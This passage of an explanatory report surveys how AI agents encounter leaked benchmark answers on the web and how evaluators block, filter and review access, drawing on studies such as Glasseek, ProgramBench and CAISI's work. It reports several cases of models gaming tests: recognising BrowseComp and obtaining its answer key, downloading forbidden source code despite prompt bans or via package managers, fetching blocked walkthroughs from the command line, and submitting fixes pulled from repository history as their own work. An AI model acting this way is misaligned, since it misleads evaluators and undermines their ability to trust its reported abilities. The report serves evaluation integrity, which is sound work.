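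Two reviewers audited a small part of the corpus more closely than the rest: 30 records from the open-problem papers of a learning theory conference. They labelled 16 partially solved and 14 open. Only 2.9% of the whole corpus is labelled partially solved, so many of the records labelled open elsewhere probably have partial solutions too.

Yao and colleagues did look for existing solutions to the 200 problems in their benchmark, of which 90 are still open and 110 were solved in 2026. They included a solved problem only if they could find no earlier solution. When they reviewed a previous version, which had 90 problems in total, they removed or reclassified six. They removed one because its answer was already in the literature and another because someone had refuted the claimed solution, and they moved four from the open group to the solved group. One of those four asks whether the infinite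 sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … is irrational.

### What a model can learn from a listing

A model that opens a listing during a test will at least find the problem's status. The label "open" suggests that there is no proof to copy, which may lead the model to give up early. A more specific label can help with the mathematics. For example, "falsifiable" means that a finite counterexample would settle the problem, so a computer search may be worth trying.

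An entry for a solved problem usually gives the direction of the answer too. Problem 164, for example, is marked "proved". The answer to Problem 882 is a size instead of a yes or no. The task is to find how large a set of whole numbers up to *n* can be if no subset's total divides another's. Bloom's summary includes a formula for such sets, one of which is {4, 6, 7}, with totals 4, 6, 7, 10, 11, 13 and 17. A model that reads the formula still has to prove that it works, but no longer has to discover it.

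Even when a problem is listed as open, a model that looks up partial results can find much of the work already done. For problem 143, three mathematicians have already proved that the sets are sparse in one of the two senses. Problem 1105 consists of two questions about colouring networks, one for cycles and one for paths. When Aletheia attempted it, Bloom's page already mentioned unpublished work that settled the question for paths, and a 2005 paper had settled the one for cycles. A model that read the page would have had only the question for cycles left to solve, and it could have found that answer in the 2005 paper.

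The references and comments may also lead to a complete proof, as they did for problem 152. Yao and colleagues therefore had to separate their problems from the original listings. At least 35 of the original problem files recorded the answer to a solved problem in the benchmark, so the researchers kept all such files out of the test environment. They also checked that their own files contained no answers, links to status pages or identifiers from the listings. An identifier can be as useful as a link, because a model with web access can search for "Erdős problem 152" and find the page and its discussion thread.

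## Finding test answers online

Researchers first measured search-time contamination on tests with answer keys, which let an evaluator check whether a page the model read contained the question and its answer. Most of these tests ask for something short, such as a name, a number or a multiple-choice letter, so a model that finds the key can copy the answer at once. With an open problem, the model may still have to adapt a proof it finds.

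Researchers publish benchmarks, including the answers, so that others can repeat their tests. Many of the datasets are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and AI models. Some benchmark makers require users to request access. Others add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. But in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found copies that other people had posted without access controls, and some no longer had the canary string.

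### The Scale AI study

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, on questions from three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer with a search engine.

For each question, the researchers checked whether any web address the agents had retrieved contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. By this measure, the agents found the dataset with its answers for about 3% of questions. Their written reasoning often mentioned finding the question and answer there.

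The measure misses copies on other websites and copies on Hugging Face under unexpected names. It could also flag a harmless page, because for HLE it looks only for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". Even when an address matches, the agent may not have used the answer.

Two versions of the study's abstract give different figures for the effect on scores. In the longer version, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15% when the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. The shorter version, for a NeurIPS workshop paper also called *Search-Time Data Contamination*, gives a difference of up to 20% on HLE. This figure comes before any mention of blocking, so it appears to compare the affected HLE questions with the rest of HLE. The 15% figure is the better estimate of how much the leaks raised accuracy, because it compares the same questions with and without access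 to the site.

If both the 3% and the 15 points are typical, the leaks added about 0.45 points to a benchmark score (3% of 15). Han and colleagues point out that small differences matter on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points. Half a point could change the order of two models that are nearly level, but it would not explain o3's lead. Their main argument is that a score is harder to rely on when some of the answers may have been copied.

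They also tested the agents with search turned off, which lowered scores far more than blocking Hugging Face did. The agent Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. GPQA scores hardly changed in any condition, presumably because the models didn't need search for most of the questions they got right.

In another condition, the agents could search only pages from before the benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with the unrestricted web but well above the scores without search. Copies and discussions of the questions on other sites may therefore have helped the agents too, but the experiment cannot separate this explanation from others. Newer pages can also contain legitimate information, and Perplexity's date filter may let through pages that have no date in their metadata.

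### Three kinds of leak

A page about a benchmark need not contain the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three kinds of leak and use a different method to detect each:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage** occurs when a search returns an address that points to benchmark material, whether or not the agent opens the page. The detector compares addresses with a list of patterns, which includes dataset names, GitHub, and flashcard and exam-preparation sites. The list also includes general words such as "quiz" and "test", so some matches are probably harmless.
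- **Question-context leakage** occurs when a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage from which somebody wrote it, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
- **Explicit answer leakage** occurs when a page contains both the question and its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges this. It has to find long verbatim passages of the question paired with the right answer. A practice question about a patient of a different age does not count, and neither does a medical guideline from which the agent could work out the answer.

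Wang and colleagues checked the answer-leak detector against human judgement. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, 37 of the 39 steps it flagged were real leaks, a precision of about 95%. On another set, Medbullets, they labelled the first 160 questions by hand. Precision was 100%, and recall, the share of real leaks that the detector caught, was 83.3%. The recall figure is based on at most 12 leaks, since the detector flagged only ten steps in the whole Medbullets set.

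Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning are fully visible. For six medical question sets, the table shows how often the agent encountered benchmark-related web addresses and leaked answers, and how it scored with and without search. HLE-149 is a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE.

| Question set | Questions | Benchmark-related address | Leaked answer | Score without search | Score with search |
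|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.00% | 91.28% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 91.96% | 94.86% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.47% | 87.34% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.45% | 40.61% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.44% | 24.83% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.15% | 76.17% |

The agent found a leaked answer to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA. These questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums have reposted them for years. MedXpertQA, which dates from 2025, had the fewest answer leaks, although 40.6% of its questions led to a benchmark-related address.

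On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time at the step where the leak appeared and 79% of the time at the next step. Part of that increase may come from the agent giving an answer where it previously had none, because Wang and colleagues counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong. Some pages listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, which at first led the agent to pick the wrong letter.

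The researchers also estimated how a leak changes the chance of reaching a correct answer at any given step, using a statistical method from medical survival studies. An explicit answer leak multiplied that chance by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the question set. The highest figure, for HLE-149, is based on only three questions and has a confidence interval from 2.5 to 32. The other two kinds of leak gave no consistent benefit. But on four of the sets, an agent that had found the text of a question was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find its answer at a later step.

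### How much of the gain from search is leakage

Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, with the highest figure on HLE-149. Search raised the agent's score on that set by 9.4 points, but leaks do not account for the whole gain, based on the numbers of questions involved.

The agent answered 23 of the 149 questions correctly without search and 37 with it, a gain of 14 questions, or 9.4 percentage points. According to the detector, the agent found leaked answers to only three questions, and it got all three right. These leaks can therefore account for at most 3 of the 14 extra correct answers, or about 2 of the 9.4 points. Some of the other 11 may reflect leaks that the detector missed or luck in a single run, but many probably came from ordinary research, such as finding a relevant paper.

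The 4% figure appears to come from a different calculation. A search returned a benchmark-related address for 72 of the questions, and the agent answered 21 of these correctly (29.17%). It answered 16 of the other 77 correctly (20.78%). Its overall score of 24.83% is 4.05 points higher than its score on those 77. This difference measures inflation only if the agent would also have scored 20.78% on the other 72 questions without a leak. Wang and colleagues state that they assume the two groups are similarly difficult, but the agent's own searches determined which group each question fell into, so the assignment was not random.

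The HLE-149 results give some reason to doubt the assumption. When the three questions with leaked answers are excluded, the agent still answered 18 of the remaining 69 in the first group correctly (26.1%). Most of the gap between the groups therefore comes from questions for which the detector found no leaked answer. The groups are also small enough that, even if they were equally difficult, a gap as large as the original one would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

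On MedMCQA, the same calculation implausibly suggests that leaks lowered the agent's score by 2.9 points, because it scored 90.24% on questions with no benchmark-related address and 87.34% overall. Yet the agent found leaked answers to 507 questions and got about 95% of those right. A likely explanation is that the agent searches more on hard questions, and each extra search is another chance to come across benchmark material. The questions with leaks would then be harder than the others.

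For MedMCQA, a rough estimate is that the leaks gave the agent about 114 extra correct answers, or 5.4 points of its 14.9-point gain from search. This assumes that without search it would have answered the 507 questions at its usual rate of 72.47%. The effect would be larger if those questions were harder than average, and smaller if the agent would have answered many of them through ordinary searching anyway.

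A leak can also make almost no difference to the score. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the first 100 MedQA questions, and for 60 of them it visited pages containing the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it almost certainly didn't need most of those pages. The leak rate also depends on where an agent searches. Another agent, Valyu, draws on selected professional sources and had no leaks on the same 100 questions. But Valyu does search the medical database PubMed, and it had leaks on 65 or 78 of 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test based on PubMed abstracts. The paper gives both numbers.

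### Running the same questions again

Evaluators can avoid comparing questions of different difficulty by closing off the leaks and rerunning the agent on the same questions. Han and colleagues did this for Hugging Face. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) did it more broadly for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 browsing questions. They counted a leak only if a search or page request matched a list of benchmark-related terms and a language model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question. They then filtered out web pages that might contain answers and restricted the agents' access to local files. The table shows the results for five models.

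| Model | Questions with a leak | Score on those questions before blocking | Score on them after blocking | Fall in score on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |

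Pang and colleagues were presenting a competing agent, so they had an interest in finding leaks in the others. Their figures still allow a direct check on estimates of the leaks' effect made by comparing leaked with unleaked questions. Agents-A1 scored 91.6% on the leaked questions and, calculating from its overall score, about 60% on the rest, which suggests an effect of 32 points. When the leaked questions were rerun after blocking, its score on them fell by 45 points. Those questions were harder than average for this model, so the comparison understated the effect. For BigBang-V1, the comparison overstated the effect, giving 17.5 points when the score on the same questions fell by only 11.5.

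Leaks had little effect on the overall scores of most of these models. The main exception is Agents-A1, which was less than a point behind Apodex-mini before blocking and almost six points behind afterwards. It also went from 1.8 points ahead of the agent that Pang and colleagues built to 3.3 points behind it.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, note that blocking may also change the rest of the agent's search, for example by sending it to pages it would otherwise not open. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment described earlier, models did worse with a search tool stripped of every supporting document than with no tools at all. Blocking copies of a benchmark removes far less, but misleading pages that take their place may still cause some of the fall in a score.

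Blocking also doesn't remove what the model has memorized. Pang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without web or file access, so a correct answer after blocking may still come from memory.

Luo and Peng tried to isolate the effect of the answer itself by giving each model the same question under three conditions. In the first, the model had only the usual sources. In the second, it also had a source containing the correct answer. In the third, the added source had the same form but contained a wrong answer of a similar type and length. If models benefited merely from having an extra source, scores in the second and third conditions would be similar.

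In a test of three models on 135 questions, each tried with four kinds of tool, researchers planted either the correct answer or a wrong one. The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the planted answer was correct, so they were using it. This gap does not measure how much a leak helps, because a planted wrong answer can also mislead a model that would otherwise have been right. In a further test, the researchers split the answer between two sources, so that neither was enough alone. The two models tested still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher when the combined answer was correct. A detector that looks for the question and answer together on one page would tend to miss such a leak.

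The planted answers also hid a difference between models. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models led the smaller by 5.0 points with only the usual sources, but trailed it by 0.6 points when the correct answer was available, a difference too small to show that the order had reversed. A weaker model can do about as well as a stronger one when there is an answer to copy. These were small models from 2024 working with planted sources, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current agents on the live web.

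### When a model recognises the test

An agent may come across a leaked answer while researching a question. It may also work out that the question comes from a benchmark and search for the benchmark instead. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident-tracking site, reports that Anthropic's model recognised that it was being evaluated, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained answers from the key.

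Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores in March 2026, after a better method of detecting cheating flagged cases that the original checks had missed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the new method flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in the multi-agent configuration. These can include answers that the agents came across by chance, as well as cases in which they recognised the test. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions in this configuration for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model answered five correctly in the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

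Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore answer most of its flagged questions without the leaks. For its best single-agent result, Anthropic marked three more solutions as wrong instead of running the flagged questions again. This stricter approach lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%, which may slightly understate what the model could have done without the leaks.

Pang and colleagues found similar behaviour in the logs of other agents. In one run, the model wrote that the question was probably from a benchmark and searched for its exact wording. The results included a dataset entry with the answer, which the model then submitted. But it had already found the same answer in independent sources, so the leak may not have affected the result. In another run, the model found a GitHub discussion about a mistake in the answer key and repeated the correction in its reasoning, yet the grader marked its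 final answer wrong. Searches for the benchmark are evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but they don't establish whether it needed the answer it found.

### Traces of earlier test runs

Testing can put answers online, because researchers often publish the logs of their experiments so that others can check them. Pang and colleagues found an agent that had opened evaluation logs on Hugging Face, where it could read an earlier agent's final answer and whether that answer had been marked correct. Another agent opened a GitHub file containing a different model's complete record of working on the same question. Such a record can be more useful than an answer key, because it may also contain the search queries, evidence and reasoning. Some research papers also print example questions with their correct answers.

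Han and colleagues warned in 2025 that published search logs could spread benchmark data beyond its original source. They still released the complete logs of their own experiments so that others could audit the results. Without such logs, outsiders could not check how an agent reached its answers.

An agent's searches can leave public traces even if nobody deliberately publishes them. In its blog post on the BrowseComp cases, Anthropic describes commercial websites that automatically create a lasting page for each visitor's search. When an agent searches such a site, its query can become part of a public web address, which search engines may list. A later agent working on the same question is likely to try similar queries and may find the page. In one of Anthropic's runs, an agent correctly concluded that other AI agents had searched for the same puzzle and that the pages they left did not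 contain the answer.

These pages contain less information than a published log. They may show how an earlier agent divided up the question or which answer it was considering, and a wrong guess could mislead the next agent. They may also make it obvious that the question belongs to a test. They can accumulate every time an evaluator runs the benchmark on the live web, whereas somebody has to upload a copied dataset.

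## Ways of restricting and checking access

Evaluators can ask a model not to look up answers, block some or all of its web access, or check afterwards what it read. These methods are meant to prevent or detect what CAISI calls solution contamination, which happens when an agent solves a task using information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. A test on a conjecture solved this year should imitate research before the solution appeared, so using the new proof is contamination, but using older literature is not. Contamination can also come from sources other than the web. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI's agents found one answer in a configuration file that contained it by accident.

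### Telling the model not to look

The easiest measure is an instruction in the prompt, which works only if the model obeys it. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 programming tasks. In each task, the model receives a finished program, such as the database SQLite or the video tool FFmpeg, and its documentation, but not its source code (the human-readable text from which the program was built). The model has to write new code that behaves the same way. All the programs come from public GitHub repositories, so a model with web access can download the original code.

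The standard test has no internet connection. In an extra experiment, the researchers gave four models unrestricted internet access but told them in the prompt not to cheat. Nine language-model judges then checked the record of each attempt for signs that the model had looked up the source code or submitted a thin wrapper around the original program. A majority of judges found a violation on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. For the first three models, source-code lookup accounted for 79–95% of the flagged runs.

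The ban did not keep the stronger models away from the code. It may still have reduced cheating, but the researchers do not report a comparable run without the ban. GPT 5 mini's low rate may also have little to do with obeying the ban. It averaged 15 calls per task in the standard test, compared with 475 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it had far fewer opportunities to break the rules.

Some violations may be misunderstandings, because it is hard to state exactly what a model is allowed to look up. While working on FFmpeg, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hesitated over whether it could download a component in the same repository as the forbidden code. Other models got around the wording, for instance by downloading the source code through a package manager (a program that installs software libraries) instead of directly from GitHub.

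CAISI also found faults in its own rules. It had never told models not to look up Cybench walkthroughs. In another test, where models attack a known software flaw, the prompt banned looking up any more information about the flaw, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download and inspect the target's source code. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, also by CAISI, therefore advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others. If a rule isn't enforced, a model that breaks it can outscore an equally capable model that follows it.

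A rule for open problems would be even harder to write. "Do not look for a solution" does not specify whether a model may read a paper about a more general question. Also, a page that contains a solution often cannot be identified without opening it.

### Blocking named sites

A blocklist is a list of addresses that the harness will not open. Anthropic uses one for Humanity's Last Exam. According to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, an online summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocks sources known to discuss the test in both the search tool and the page-fetching tool. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviews every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 ends with the blocklist, and a Hacker News reader noticed that it includes a link to Hacker News. Publishing the list lets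 other evaluators use the same restrictions, but it also tells people where to find discussions of the questions.

A blocklist misses every page that nobody thought to include. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, the agents could still reach copies elsewhere. A blocklist is even harder to compile for open problems, because a solution may appear in a preprint, a code repository, a forum comment or a news article, and may have gone online the day before the test. Blocking arXiv, the main preprint site for mathematics, would remove many solutions, but also much of the literature that a researcher would legitimately use.

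If a block covers only the search and fetching tools, a model that can run code on a connected machine can still request a blocked page directly, as GPT-5 did when it downloaded a Cybench walkthrough from the command line. CAISI describes blocking at the network level, which applies to every program in the sandbox.

An allowlist lets the model reach only the sites that the evaluator has named. CAISI now uses one for hacking tests, which permits package installation and certain approved sites. It wrote this policy after reviewing how its agents had used the internet. Installing software was the most common use, but some agents read documentation or looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorisations.

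CAISI removes internet access completely for programming tests. An allowlist that permits package installation could still expose answers, because packages contain source code. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in public software, OpenAI's o3 installed the latest version of a library and read its fix for the bug.

### Reviewing the logs

In log review, the model is allowed to search, and evaluators look for violations afterwards. In the live-web condition of their test, Yao and colleagues log every address the model fetches and compare it with the known sources of the solution. The harness first converts addresses to a standard form, so that different links to the same preprint or repository count as one source. The comparison shows clearly when the model has opened a listed page, but it does not flag an unlisted blog post or a search result whose short extract reveals the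 idea.

People can also read the transcripts, but this takes too long at scale, so CAISI uses language models as reviewers. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving each reviewer a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone, and a category for anything not on the list. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, then checked their reports by hand to refine the instructions. It also combines the verdicts of several models.

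Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them noticeably more reliable, because they could see when a model had reached the answer another way. An evaluator can do the same for a recently solved conjecture, but not for a problem that is still open, because it has no intended solution.

CAISI found successful cheating through lookups in 0.3% of its Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs, and treats both figures as lower bounds. The much higher rates on ProgramBench are compatible with these figures because CAISI counted only attempts in which cheating produced a successful solution, while Yang and colleagues counted every violation. CAISI's logs also came from older models, and finding the source code nearly completes a ProgramBench task.

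Reviewers often disagree about what counts as cheating. On ProgramBench, the nine judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks for the three stronger models. These percentages may make disagreement look more serious than it is if one dissenting judge is enough to count. Nine judges who each made independent mistakes on 5% of clear-cut tasks would fail to be unanimous on 37% of them. A better measure is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across 786 reviewed attempts it was 0.57, which the researchers call moderate.

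Even careful judges would disagree about some cases. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of several outside libraries stored on its machine, though not the code of the program it had to rebuild. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. In another task, it downloaded the public documentation of the original program's code library. Only four judges objected, so the attempt counted as clean. Reviewers would face similar disputes if a model working on an open problem read a page that contained a partial result or a closely related theorem.

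As with BrowseComp, Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's published score on Humanity's Last Exam after a better detector found three more cases of cheating. In February 2026, the company lowered the model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Yang and colleagues first hoped to allow internet access and penalise cheating. They gave up because the models kept finding new ways to obtain the code, the permitted uses were hard to define, and the judges' verdicts were too inconsistent to settle borderline cases. Blocking the internet was simpler and more rigorous. It also suited their tasks, since the model could learn from the program itself how the new version should behave.

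### Limiting search to material before a date

A date limit is meant to restrict a model to the web as it was before the answer appeared. The obvious method is to use a search engine's own date filter. Forecasting researchers have tested this filter thoroughly, because they often ask models to "predict" events that have already happened and need to hide the outcome.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of the date filters on two search engines, using almost 400 questions for each. With Google's filter, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page containing major information from after the cutoff date, and searches for 41% returned a page that gave the answer directly. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

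The leaks made forecasts look much better. The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A model scored 0.24 with documents free of leaks and 0.10 with documents that strongly or directly revealed the outcome. Without the leaks, the model was hardly better than always answering "50%", which would score 0.25.

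Some pages leaked later information because their owners had updated them after publication. Others showed links to newer articles beside the old text, or had the wrong date in their metadata. Even missing information could reveal an outcome. Leaks were more common with cutoffs in 2021 and 2022 than with recent ones, probably because the older pages had had more time to change.

A filter that goes by a page's original date would also let the model see later additions to a problem listing, such as the link to a proof on the page for Erdős problem 152.

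The order of search results can also leak information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. Articles about conflict in the Middle East were prominent, although the date became associated with the Israel–Hamas war only in 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit gave largely neutral results. Similarly, a new mathematical proof might raise an obscure old paper in the rankings and lead a model to the lemma it needs, even if the proof itself is hidden.

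One remedy is to inspect everything the search tools return. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a language model filter that checks both the search results and the full text of any page the agent opens. It removes any item with a sign of a later date, regardless of topic. Checking only the search results would be insufficient, because a page with a harmless title can contain the answer, and it may show a date that the search result omits. The filtering model also receives the true outcome, so it can check for text that reveals that outcome. For an unsolved problem, it would have to rely on dates and general signs of a solution.

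### How frozen retrieval works

Yao and colleagues rely on stored page histories for their frozen retrieval condition, in which a model can search only material that was public before a fixed date. It works as follows:

1. The researchers set one cutoff, 6 January 2026, for every problem and tell the model what it is. They chose a date one week before the earliest solution they had found.
2. The model sends a search query to the harness, which searches arXiv, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer sites MathOverflow and Mathematics Stack Exchange, and OpenAlex, an index of academic publications. It refuses requests for other sites.
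3. For each result, the harness retrieves the version that existed at the cutoff. On arXiv, this is the last version posted before the cutoff of a paper first submitted before then. On Wikipedia, it is the last earlier revision. On the question-and-answer sites, the harness leaves out later questions, answers and comments.
4. The harness checks the result again, this time against the historical text that the model will see.

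The last step is necessary because search engines index the current text of pages. Suppose a Wikipedia article about a conjecture gained the sentence "A counterexample was found in July 2026". If a model searches for the conjecture's name and "counterexample", that sentence may cause the article to match. The harness would show the January version, which lacks the sentence, but the model could infer from the match that a counterexample exists. Checking the query result against the January text can catch such matches.

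OpenAlex sometimes merges the record of a preprint with that of the published paper, and the merged record can contain an abstract written after the cutoff. As an extra precaution, the harness shows only records of journal articles and conference papers.

All 50 problems in the test, including ten that are still open, have the same cutoff date, so announcing it does not tell the model which ones people have since solved. An evaluator who uses all 110 solved problems in the full benchmark may need an earlier cutoff, because the earliest solutions date from 5 January.

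Frozen retrieval cannot hide a solution that was public before the cutoff but that nobody had connected with the problem. It may not remove the ranking leak either, because deleting false matches does not restore the January order of the remaining results. The model also loses access to sources with no reliable history, such as many personal websites and blogs.

### Supplying an offline library

Evaluators can avoid live search by copying a collection of documents into the sandbox, as Adamczewski and Bloom do with mathematics papers. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* recommends a similar approach for forecasting, using saved copies of web pages with reliable dates.

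A fixed collection does not change between runs, so every model has the same material and other researchers can repeat the test. The evaluator can also search the whole collection for a known solution before the test starts, which is impossible with the web. If the search tool was also built from the old material, the model cannot learn from today's search rankings.

An offline collection can still contain the answer, for example in an overlooked solution under a different name. Software libraries need the same care as papers. Yang and colleagues found that models read code from package caches, the folders where package managers keep copies of what they have downloaded. A collection that ends in 2022 excludes a 2026 proof, but it also lacks several years of background results that a mathematician working today could use.

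### Removing the network

The strictest measure is to disconnect the sandbox from the internet, as Yang and colleagues do in their standard test. They still list the forbidden methods in the prompt, because models might otherwise waste time attempting them. The prompt also includes a threat to publish the record of any violation on "an online wall of shame".

In Yao and colleagues' closed-book condition, the model has no retrieval tools and runs every command offline. Each command has its own restricted user account and a private view of the system that contains only the files for that attempt, the Lean software and the libraries it needs. A filter in the operating system prevents programs from opening the sockets they would need to communicate over a network. The researchers run a 20-item check of these restrictions on every machine they use.

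A disconnected model cannot install software or consult documentation, so the evaluator has to provide what it needs. Yao and colleagues, for example, include a ready-built copy of Mathlib. If the evaluator forgets a necessary tool, a low score may reflect the missing tool instead of the model's ability. AI developers have also disclosed cases in which isolation failed.

A model without network access can still use code it remembers. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by requiring models to write in a different language from the original code. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and hardly changed for the others. The drop for the Claude models might mean they had been relying on memory, but the rule also pushed models towards Python, which suited some of them better than the language they would have chosen. The experiment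 therefore gives no clear estimate of how much the models remembered.

Evaluators do not always say whether models had internet access. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had run it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly recommend either setting. CAISI now asks benchmark developers to specify what access a model should have. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance (closed 31 March 2026), CAISI acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

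### Tools that run on the provider's computers

An offline sandbox does not stop every search, because the model usually runs somewhere else. The agent program has to send the conversation to the company that hosts the model and receive the reply, so at least one connection must stay open. Some of these companies also offer web search. They run the search on their own computers and add the results to what the model reads, which works even if the sandbox is completely disconnected.

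Yao and colleagues handle this with a gateway, a program that all messages to the model must pass through. In the closed-book and frozen conditions, it removes the provider's web tools from each request. In every condition, it also removes tools that would run code on the provider's computers or connect to other remote services, since the sandbox can't control what those tools reach. The gateway sends all requests to the model under test, including minor ones that the agent program makes in the background. Otherwise, the agent program might hand part of the work to a different model.

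A separate local service provides the permitted search tools and a way to test a proof before submitting it. This test checks the Lean code and confirms that the theorem is unchanged. It does not use the reference answer, so the model cannot learn the official answer to a yes-or-no question from the test.

### Clues in the task itself

The files an evaluator gives the model can reveal as much as a web page. In the benchmark of Yao and colleagues, the original labels began with O for open problems and with R, E or N for solved ones. A model that saw a few of these labels might work out which problems had solutions. The researchers relabeled the problems P001 to P200 in scrambled order, gave all the files the same style of heading and removed lines that stated a problem's status.

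They changed titles and background notes as well as the comments that hinted at answers. They turned a title that stated the result into a question and deleted sentences that hinted at the method of proof. Wikipedia links now lead to a revision from before the solution, and 16 problems cite an earlier edition of the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of problems in group theory. These changes matter even without a network connection.

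Programming tasks can contain clues that are easy to overlook. A repository, for example, normally includes its history, which records every change and often who made it. On SWE-bench Verified, some models used this history to switch to a later version in which the bug was already fixed, then submitted the difference as their own work. The benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole in October 2025. Yang and colleagues delete the history and start a new one with a single anonymous entry.

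The researchers originally built each program in the environment the model would use, then ran a script to delete the source code. These scripts often missed hidden files and build leftovers, which models later found. The researchers now build the program elsewhere and copy over only the executable and its documentation. The model can run the executable but not read its contents, so it cannot decompile it. Before grading, the researchers delete any copy of the original program from the submission, so a wrapper that calls the original will not work.

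Cleaning cannot always hide what the task is. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the GitHub repository a program came from by reading the program's help text, then downloaded the source code. A famous conjecture is just as easy to identify. The solved problems in Yao and colleagues' benchmark include the Jacobian conjecture, which a model that knows algebra well will recognise from its statement, whatever the file is called. If the live web is available, the model can then search for the conjecture by name.

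## The same problems with and without the web

An evaluator can measure how much a score depends on web access by giving a model the same problems with and without it. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported the most direct experiment of this kind on research mathematics. They tested seven models on 50 of the 200 problems in their benchmark. Mathematicians or AI systems had solved 40 of the 50 earlier in 2026, and the other ten were still open.

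Each model attempted every problem once closed-book, once with frozen retrieval and once with the live web. Each attempt lasted up to three hours and ran on five processor cores with 24 GB of memory. To succeed, the model had to submit a Lean proof that two independent checkers accepted and, for a yes-or-no question, the correct answer.

The researchers ran the full experiment in two versions. In the native version, an attempt ended when the agent stopped working. In the continuation version, the harness resumed the session if the agent stopped early. With seven models, this gave 14 runs in each condition and 2,100 attempts in total.

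Most of the problems are hard. The researchers rated each one's importance from 1 to 5, and 21 of the 40 solved problems got a 5, including Erdős's unit distance problem, which is about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. AI systems had produced the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 solutions, and people had done so for the other 13.

### Scores in the three conditions

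The table shows how many of the 40 solved problems each model proved in the continuation version. The last column is the access gap, the live-web score minus the closed-book score on the same problems.

| Model | Closed-book | Frozen retrieval | Live web | Access gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 20 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 12 |
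| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
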